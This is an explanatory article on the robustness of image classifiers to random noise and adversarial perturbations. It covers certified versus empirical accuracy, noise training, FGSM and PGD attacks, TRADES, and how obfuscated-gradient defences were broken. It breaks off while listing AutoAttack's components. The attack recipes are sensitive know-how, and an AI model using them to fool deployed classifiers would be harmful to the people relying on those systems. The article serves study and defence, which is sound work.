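# Robust training against white noise and adversarial perturbations, and what it leaves open for structured perturbations

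## What counts as noise, an attack and a guarantee

Robust training methods train neural networks to give the same answer when their inputs change slightly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "7". An adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel a picture when added to its pixels. From about 2014, researchers trained networks to resist these patterns, and from 2017 some also proved, for individual pictures, that no pattern below a given size could change the label.

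Networks in use also have to handle motion blur, tilted cameras and poor light. Resistance to faint patterns may or may not help with these changes, and it is easy to get confused about this because researchers use "noise" and "robust" in several senses.

### Scores and margins

A classifier computes a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Many networks end with softmax, which turns the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

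The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a handwritten 7 gets 5.1 for "7", 3.8 for "1" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.3. The predicted label is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

Robustness then depends on how far the margin can fall as the picture changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020) write this as a minimisation in *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness. Let f_y(x′) be the score of the correct class y on an altered picture x′, and f_j(x′) the score of another class j. For each j, they find the smallest value of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all allowed altered pictures. If that value is above zero for every wrong class, no allowed change can flip the label.

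### Which changes count

The perturbation set is the set of altered pictures on which the label must stay the same. Somebody has to choose this set, and Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligibly small one reveals little about a network's real robustness, while a very large one includes pictures so different from the original that a new label would be reasonable.

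The set of allowed pictures is usually a ball, meaning all pictures within some distance ε of the original. In an ℓ∞ ball, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computers commonly store pixel values as grey levels from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) allows a change of up to 8 grey levels. A pixel at level 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other pixel may also change by up to 8 levels at the same time.

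There are too many such pictures to test one by one. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If we count only whole grey levels and ignore pixels near pure black or white, each value has 17 options, which gives 17 to the power 3,072 pictures, or roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros.

In an ℓ2 ball, distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, so the limit applies to all the values together. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could change a single value by about 127 grey levels, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 each. For a picture with just two pixels, Li and colleagues note, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle. Radii in the two norms are not comparable, since the corners of the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the original colour image,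 well beyond 0.5. There are other norms, such as ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels, but ℓ∞ is the standard one in training for provable robustness, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) remark when they adopt it in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

### Two meanings of "white noise"

In signal processing, white noise consists of random samples that have mean zero, are uncorrelated with one another, and on average spread their power evenly over all frequencies. To add white noise to a picture, a program draws an independent value for each pixel, most often from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation σ measures the typical size of the noise, but Gaussian noise has no maximum size.

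Verification researchers, who try to prove properties of networks, use "white noise" in a quite different sense. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, write that early work in their field established robustness against norm-based perturbations, "often referred to as white noise". Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, define "white noise robustness" most plainly, as robustness over an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ set centred on the input. This definition involves no randomness, and the set includes both harmless speckle and the worst pattern an attacker could compute.

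Under both meanings, no rule relates a pixel to its neighbours. Pixels vary completely independently in the ℓ∞ ball, while those in the ℓ2 ball are slightly less independent because they share a budget.

Random noise and adversarial perturbations also differ in size. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, includes a test that adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 to every pixel of a handwritten 7. The standard deviation is 0.5, which is half the distance from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, only about one pixel in twenty would stay within 8/255 of its original value, so the noisy image would essentially never fall inside the ℓ∞ ball of that radius. A proof of robustness over the ball therefore does not cover this noise, nor do good results on this noise show that the network is robust within the ball.

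A single paper can mix the two meanings of noise. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) checked a prototype Airbus network that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people on the ground. They define noise as an ℓ∞ ball, but when they discuss their results they attribute it to camera sensors, electronics and low light, which produce noise that isn't chosen to be the worst case in a ball.

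They also found the network considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness changes. At equal sizes, the definitions already guarantee that noise is at least as hard, so the experiment can only show how large the difference is. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so every brightness change of up to ε lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and a network that is robust over the whole ball is also robust to those changes.

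### Three things "robust" can mean

Someone worried about a bad camera may only want the network to be right on most draws of random noise. A tester can estimate the probability of a correct label by adding noise many times and counting how often the label is right. *SAVER* sets this kind of requirement, that the noisy 7 is still labelled a 7 with high probability. A network that fails on one draw in a million easily meets it, but an attacker can search for that draw.

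The natural way to test a network against an attacker is to attack it. An attack searches the perturbation set for a picture that the network gets wrong, typically by following the direction of pixel change in which the error grows fastest. A successful search gives the tester a concrete failure, but an unsuccessful one is only weak evidence of robustness. Attacks are heuristic, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) stress in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and can miss adversarial inputs that exist.

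The strictest requirement is a proof that the label is correct on every picture in the set. A program called a verifier attempts this proof, usually by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds across the whole set. If the bound is above zero, the label is correct on every picture. Brückner and Lomuscio list the possible verdicts as safe, unsafe (with a concrete counterexample) and undecided.

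Verifiers often return "undecided", which can mean that the verifier's lower bound was too loose or that time ran out. Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds for each query, more than six hours, and recorded a timeout as unknown. Waiting longer may not help, because the exact problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow.

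Some proofs have a small probability of error, which is different from the first demand. The definition in Li and colleagues admits verifiers that rely on random sampling and have, say, a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a picture. Such a certificate still covers every picture in the perturbation set. The 0.1% is the risk that the certificate is wrong, not the share of noise draws on which the network may fail.

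### What the accuracy figures measure

A hypothetical test set has 100 pictures, each surrounded by an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The network labels 80 of the unaltered pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. An attack finds a failure for 20 of those 80, so the network's empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60 safe and leaves 15 undecided, so the certified accuracy is 45%.

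| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 20 |
| Right at first, broken by the attack | 20 |
| Survived the attack, undecided by the verifier | 15 |
| Proved safe | 45 |

Attacks and proofs both estimate the true robust accuracy, the share of pictures with no failure anywhere in their ball. It is at most 60%, because attacks have found a wrong label for 40 of the 100 pictures, and at least 45%, because 45 pictures have proofs. The other 15 are undecided. Attacks therefore bound the true figure from above and proofs bound it from below, which Li and colleagues describe as over-estimation and under-estimation.

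Suppose a stronger attack now breaks 4 of the 15, which lowers the upper figure to 56%. A better verifier then proves 6 of the remaining 11 robust, which raises the lower figure to 51%. Both figures changed because the tools did, while the network stayed the same. For the same reason, 60% empirical robust accuracy for one network and 50% certified accuracy for another do not show that the first is more robust. The first network's true robust accuracy could be below 50%, and the second's could be above 60%.

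The ordering also provides a simple check on the software. If an attack succeeds on an image that a verifier has certified as safe over the same set, one of the two programs contains a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports this comparison, and all its empirical figures are higher than the certified ones, as they should be. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the certificates are correct, because an attack that misses failures would not expose a faulty certificate.

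Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the network's errors get worse, so a lower bound on the loss corresponds to an upper bound on accuracy, and vice versa. Melis and colleagues describe training on attacks as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training in its basic form as minimising an upper bound. If an attack misses the worst picture, the estimated worst-case loss is too low and the estimated accuracy is too high.

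### Changes that move pixels together

Structured perturbations change pixels jointly, by a rule with only a few parameters. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so, as Brückner and Lomuscio explain, its new value depends on the values around it. Rotation turns the whole picture by one angle. The pixel values then vary in a highly nonlinear way, and *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) gives this as the reason proofs are much harder here than for ℓp balls. Contrast multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed grey value μ by the same factor c, and Elboher and colleagues write the new value of a pixel x as μ + c(x − μ).

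An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include even a small rotation is too large to be useful. When a black digit on a white page is turned by a few degrees, some pixels at the edge of a stroke go from black to white, so a ball that includes the turned digit needs ε close to 1. Such a ball also includes a blank page and nearly every other picture, so no classifier could be right on all of it. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) therefore defined a separate notion of robustness for changes of position and colour, and showed that the earlier notions could not capture it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes the same limitation for changes of camera viewpoint.

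Contrast is a milder case, because small changes fit inside an ordinary ball. Elboher and colleagues used a grey value of μ = 0.2585, for which a ball of radius 8/255 always contains contrast changes of up to about 4%. They wanted to check changes of 10% to 90%.

Henriksen and Lomuscio observed in 2023 that most methods of training for provable robustness supported only white noise perturbations, which in verification means any perturbation within a norm ball.

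### The pictures behind the evidence

Four public collections supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Contents | Values per picture |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | A reduced version of ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes | 12,288 |
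| ImageNet | Over a million colour photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes | 150,528 |

Results tend to be weaker for larger images. In the survey by Li and colleagues, exact verification methods reached MNIST or CIFAR-10, and several approximate methods that need less computation reached TinyImageNet. Only methods that add random noise to the input and certify the combined vote over the noisy copies reached ImageNet. Image size has also constrained industrial work. Elboher and colleagues started with 224 × 224 crops of airport video, but the network they verified was trained on versions reduced to 32 × 32.

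## Training on random noise and why attacks still worked, 1995–2019

Researchers were adding random noise to training data long before they worried about attacks. At each training step, the program adds fresh noise to the inputs and leaves the correct answers unchanged. Researchers hoped this would help the network do better on new data. *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows how the noise changes the quantity that training minimises.

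### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take a network with a single output f(x) and a target y, and train it to minimise the squared error (f(x) − y)². Let n be the noise, independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let g be the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each pixel. Small noise changes the output by about g·n, the sum of every slope times the noise at its pixel. The squared error on the noisy picture is therefore about

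(f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)(g·n) + (g·n)²

Over many draws, the middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The last term averages to σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. Training on noisy inputs therefore minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

A fuller expansion has one more term, which contains the second derivatives of the output. This term has no lower bound, so it would be bad to minimise directly, but Bishop showed that training can omit it. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains that the term vanishes when the network fits its training data, because it contains the factor f(x) − y.

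In theory, this should also help against attacks. A change of length r along the gradient g moves the output by about r‖g‖, so if the gradient is short, small changes in any direction have little effect. However, noise with standard deviation σ typically moves the output by σ‖g‖, only as much as an attack of length σ, even though the noise has a length of about σ√d on an image with d values. On CIFAR-10, the noise has to be about 55 times as long as the attack to have the same effect.

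### Errors that random noise rarely hits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They varied the weight to find a change just large enough to produce the wrong label. The method succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network.

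They also compared the adversarial changes with noise. One small MNIST network classified all its training digits correctly. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on those digits to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the attack, caused errors on 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

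Adversarial changes computed for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, computed adversarial changes for the first and scaled them up to 0.1 per pixel. The second network then misclassified 43% of the pictures, compared with 2.7% under Gaussian noise of the same size. Their possible explanation was that the errors sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered so densely that almost every picture has one nearby.

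### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, thought that adversarial examples could be explained without the pockets. In their view, networks behave too much like linear functions, whose output can change a lot when many inputs each change slightly.

Suppose the margin is a linear score on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with ε = 8/255 moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.00031, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the total has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.017. The attack's effect is larger than this standard deviation by a factor of the square root of 3,072, or about 55.

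With a margin of 0.5, the attacker needs to change each value by just over 4 grey levels. Changing each value by the full 8 levels with random signs would overcome that margin only if the score moved by nearly 29 standard deviations, which will never happen. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.7, well over the full range from black to white, to routinely move this score by 0.96.

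A network isn't linear, but its loss is roughly linear close to a given picture, so the same recipe gives an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss of a network with parameters θ, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack adds η to the picture, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This requires only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of the attacked pictures.

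They then tried noise training as a control, with noise of the same size per pixel as the attack.

| Training | Error rate on FGSM pictures, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random +0.25 or −0.25 at each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and +0.25 | 90.4% |
| FGSM pictures mixed into training | 17.9% |

Training on noise therefore gave essentially no protection against the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has, on average, no overlap with any fixed direction, so most noisy examples don't contain the change that would cause an error. Noise of this size also had little chance of working, given the arithmetic above. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, the noise would need to be 28 times larger to match the attack, which would make the digits unreadable. FGSM is also a fairly weak attack by later standards, so the error rates in the table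 are lower bounds on what stronger attacks could cause.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the explanation, taken literally, requires a picture and its attacked copy to lie on the same piece. The paper found them on different pieces, with significantly more breaks along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which rules out the literal version. But a network's output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many pieces if the slope changes little at each break, and the adding-up argument needs only that.

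### How far a random direction has to go

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the square-root relationship between random and worst-case perturbations. Let r* be the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. If the boundary between the two labels is flat, the distance to it along a random line through the picture is ‖r*‖ divided by the cosine of the angle between that line and r*. In d dimensions that cosine is typically about 1/√d, so a change in a random direction must be about √d times as large as r* to alter the label.

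The theorem also covers cases between pure noise and a full attack. Draw a random subspace with m dimensions, and let the attacker choose the shortest label-changing step r_S inside it. For a linear classifier with L classes, Fawzi and colleagues proved that

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen δ, but not on d. At δ = 0.05 both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. For a single random direction (m = 1) they are very loose. With two classes and the same δ, the walk could be anywhere from 0.3 to 33 times √d‖r*‖, and even that range comes with a probability of only 70%. Some looseness is unavoidable, since a random direction can happen to run almost parallel to the boundary.

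For networks, the theorem requires smooth boundaries that bend very little. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ of a boundary as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it, on either side, at its tightest point. For every nearby class, κ times the distance to that class's boundary must be at most (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d). The inequality then holds with probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, with an extra factor of 0.875 on the left and 1.45 on the right.

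This condition gets stricter as m shrinks. Because κ is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, the researchers estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices. They found that the condition held for subspaces with a thousandth of the picture's dimensions, which is still far more than the one dimension of a single random direction.

In experiments on four networks, with subspaces of between d/100 and d dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the formula's prediction, √(d/m)‖r*‖. These tests did not include single random directions either. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) later derived the √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, both for Gaussian noise and for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball.

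The cases between random noise and worst-case perturbations worry me most. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that fools the network, and that change may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues altered a picture by adding faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The picture looked the same as before, but a network labelled it a pineapple.

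### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

The √d factor means that networks tolerate a lot of random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues from the same factor that if a network makes even a few mistakes when noise is added to a picture, there must be a mistake very close to the clean picture.

Their argument starts from a flat boundary. Everything on the far side of it is an error, so the errors fill a half-space. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The distance to the nearest error is then

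distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33). With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves lie at a distance of about 5.54 on CIFAR-10, more than 20 times as far.

The argument assumes that the noise does not change the correct label and that the errors fill something like a half-space. The answer would be very different for other shapes. For example, a classifier that is right everywhere within 5.7 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond would also err on about 1% of the noisy copies, but its nearest error would be 25 times further away than the half-space formula predicts.

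Ford and colleagues checked which shape real networks resemble. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of copies were wrong, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and returns to the ball after each. Most pictures fell close to the half-space line for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, but the line is only a rough guide for individual pictures. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one with the same wrong label at 0.189. When any wrong label was allowed, PGD found an error at 0.024.

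Another version holds for errors of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result is about the noisy copies, and the imaginary classifier above shows why it can't be extended to the clean picture.

### What noise training achieves

If the half-space picture is roughly right, noise training could stop attacks by making errors on noisy images rare enough. To push the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5 with σ = 0.1, the network must misclassify fewer than 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of that strength, and around 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. By the half-space formula, those images have an error within a distance of 0.31.

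More training doesn't obviously fix this, because the networks memorise the training pictures. At a noise level of σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

Under PGD with 100 steps, the noise-trained networks in this study did better than ordinary ones and worse than networks trained on attacks. Ford and colleagues call the gain moderate, a more favorable assessment than that of Goodfellow and colleagues, though the networks, pictures and noise levels all differed. Training on attacks also made the CIFAR-10 network better at handling noise, as the half-space picture predicts. The exception was MNIST, where a network trained on attacks got 78.2% of digits right in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixels to black or white, which defeats small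 changes and breaks the assumption of near-linearity.

Training on random noise works well against random noise, even when only a small share of the training pictures is noisy. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with nine shares of noisy pictures, from none to all, and repeated each setting ten times. With Gaussian noise, making just 5% of the training pictures noisy substantially cut the loss on fully noisy test pictures. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, most of the gain came by 10%. They tested only random and other non-adversarial corruptions, so their results don't show whether this training helps against attacks.

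Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, did test attacks, and asked whether noise works better when it points in useful directions. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and recorded how attacks shifted the activity inside one layer. Then they added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of correlations to that layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest on clean pictures. They compared this with uncorrelated noise of the same average variance. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and they ran each experiment ten times.

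| Noise, attack at ε = 0.10 | Accuracy, noise in layer 1 | Accuracy, noise in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated, as under attack | 49% | 54% |
| Uncorrelated, variance set separately for each unit | 56% | 37% |
| Uncorrelated, equal variance | 50% | 26% |

The correlations doubled accuracy in the second layer compared with equal-variance noise. They made no clear difference in the first layer, where setting the variances separately worked better. Strong noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

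Preble and colleagues also tried ordinary Gaussian noise on the input. With σ = 0.45, it defended about as well as the correlated noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Gaussian noise did much better here than in 2014, but they also applied it during testing. Random noise at test time makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, so an attack that doesn't average over many draws can miss errors. Other researchers have used noise at prediction time to prove robustness.

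## Adversarial training and how it is tested, 2014–2026

Goodfellow and colleagues had far more success training on pictures altered by FGSM, their one-step attack, than on noisy ones. Adversarial training builds on this by attacking the network as it learns and training it on the results. It has become the predominant defence. For several years, though, it was hard to tell apart from defences that didn't work, because useless gradients can make an attack fail even if the network isn't robust.

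### Training against the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over pictures x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that most increases a fixed network's loss on one picture. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If training brought this quantity close to zero, the loss would be small for all allowed changes, so almost none of them could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum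 exactly for a large network in reasonable time.

Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to ε = 8 grey levels, and one training update went like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball, by adding random noise of at most 8 levels to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2 levels in whichever direction raises the loss.
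3. Project back into the ball. Any value more than 8 levels from its original returns to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until there have been seven of each.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting picture.

The gradient step and projection together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Take a pixel that was originally at level 120, with a random start at 125 and a gradient that keeps pointing up. It moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels, so a pixel can get nearly all the way across its 16-level range, wherever it starts.

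An ordinary update needs one gradient computation. This one needs seven more for the attack, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

The weight update treats the attacked picture as fixed, although changing the weights would change the attack. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds, since the networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

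They also checked whether PGD was missing perturbations with a much higher loss. For each of five pictures, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, but they didn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

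Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST, where they allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. They knew of no earlier network that was this robust to such a broad set of attacks.

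In early experiments with adversarial training, a small network trained on PGD images could end up giving the same answer for every input, even though it learned the task well from clean images. Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically that a simple boundary may separate the images themselves, but separating the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image takes a more complicated boundary.

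### TRADES and its trade-off parameter

The min–max objective trains on attacked pictures only, so it offers no separate control over clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of pictures the network gets wrong before any change. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the hypothetical test set of 100 pictures described earlier, the natural error was 20% and the boundary error was at least 20%.

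Training can't minimise these shares directly, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth loss. For two classes, with labels Y of +1 or −1 and a score f(X) whose sign is the prediction, their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ in the ball of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ]

The function φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term is small when the model classifies clean pictures correctly. The second term, which does not use the label, is small when the clean picture and its worst altered copy get scores with the same sign, even if that sign is wrong.

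The parameter λ sets the balance. When λ is very large, the argument of the second φ is close to zero whatever the network does, so the term is nearly constant and only clean accuracy counts. When λ is small, any disagreement between the two scores becomes expensive, and training pushes the boundary away from the pictures at the expense of clean accuracy. Other papers turn this convention around. For more than two classes, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, write the TRADES objective as

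CE(y, f(x)) + λ · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Here a larger λ means more robustness, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses before comparing its settings with another's.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a toy problem. They divided a line into strips of width ε, with alternating labels. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural and a robust error of 50%. The example is correct but somewhat contrived, because the true label changes within ε of every point. It shows what happens when ε is too large for the problem, but not whether the same conflict arises for photographs with ε = 8/255.

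On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in the original tests, some ten points better than earlier defences.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that points towards errors. If a defence removes or scrambles this gradient, PGD fails even when errors are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues found three forms of this masking and wrote an attack for each.

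Shattered gradients arise when the defence includes a step without a usable slope. Suppose a filter g rounds the pixels before they reach the network f. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is zero and PGD doesn't move. But g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can run the real filter on the forward pass and compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, especially over many steps. More generally, the attacker can compute the gradient using any smooth approximation of the filter.

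Stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time, such as the noise Preble and colleagues kept adding during testing. To attack such a defense, the attacker follows the gradient averaged over many random draws.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it, because the loop amounts to an extremely deep network. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of new variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

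These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, not counting the adversarial training that some of the papers added. The seventh kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues argued that its underlying principle offered no protection either, and that their attack failed only because of imperfections in the implementation. Of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at nearly the same ε as before, and a variant of adversarial training kept 15% at half that ε.

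Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking: single-step attacks do better than many-step ones, attackers who don't know the weights do better than those who do, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, a larger ε doesn't produce more failures, and the classifier still gets some pictures right when the attack can make changes of any size. Mądry and colleagues had already checked their own network for all of these.

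### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Inspecting each defence by hand takes expertise, and many papers tested their defences with PGD at default settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needed no tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient depends on the scale of the scores. Take the handwritten 7 from earlier, with scores of 5.1 for "7" and 3.8 for "1", and let the third-highest score be 2.5. If a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000, its answers don't change, but the probability of "7" rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein proposed another loss, the difference of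 logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified picture it is

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest) / (highest score − third-highest)

For the 7, this gives −1.3/2.6, or −0.5, and multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the result. The loss becomes positive when the predicted label is wrong.

Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

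AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a particular wrong class, repeated for nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores and no gradients, so masking doesn't stop it.

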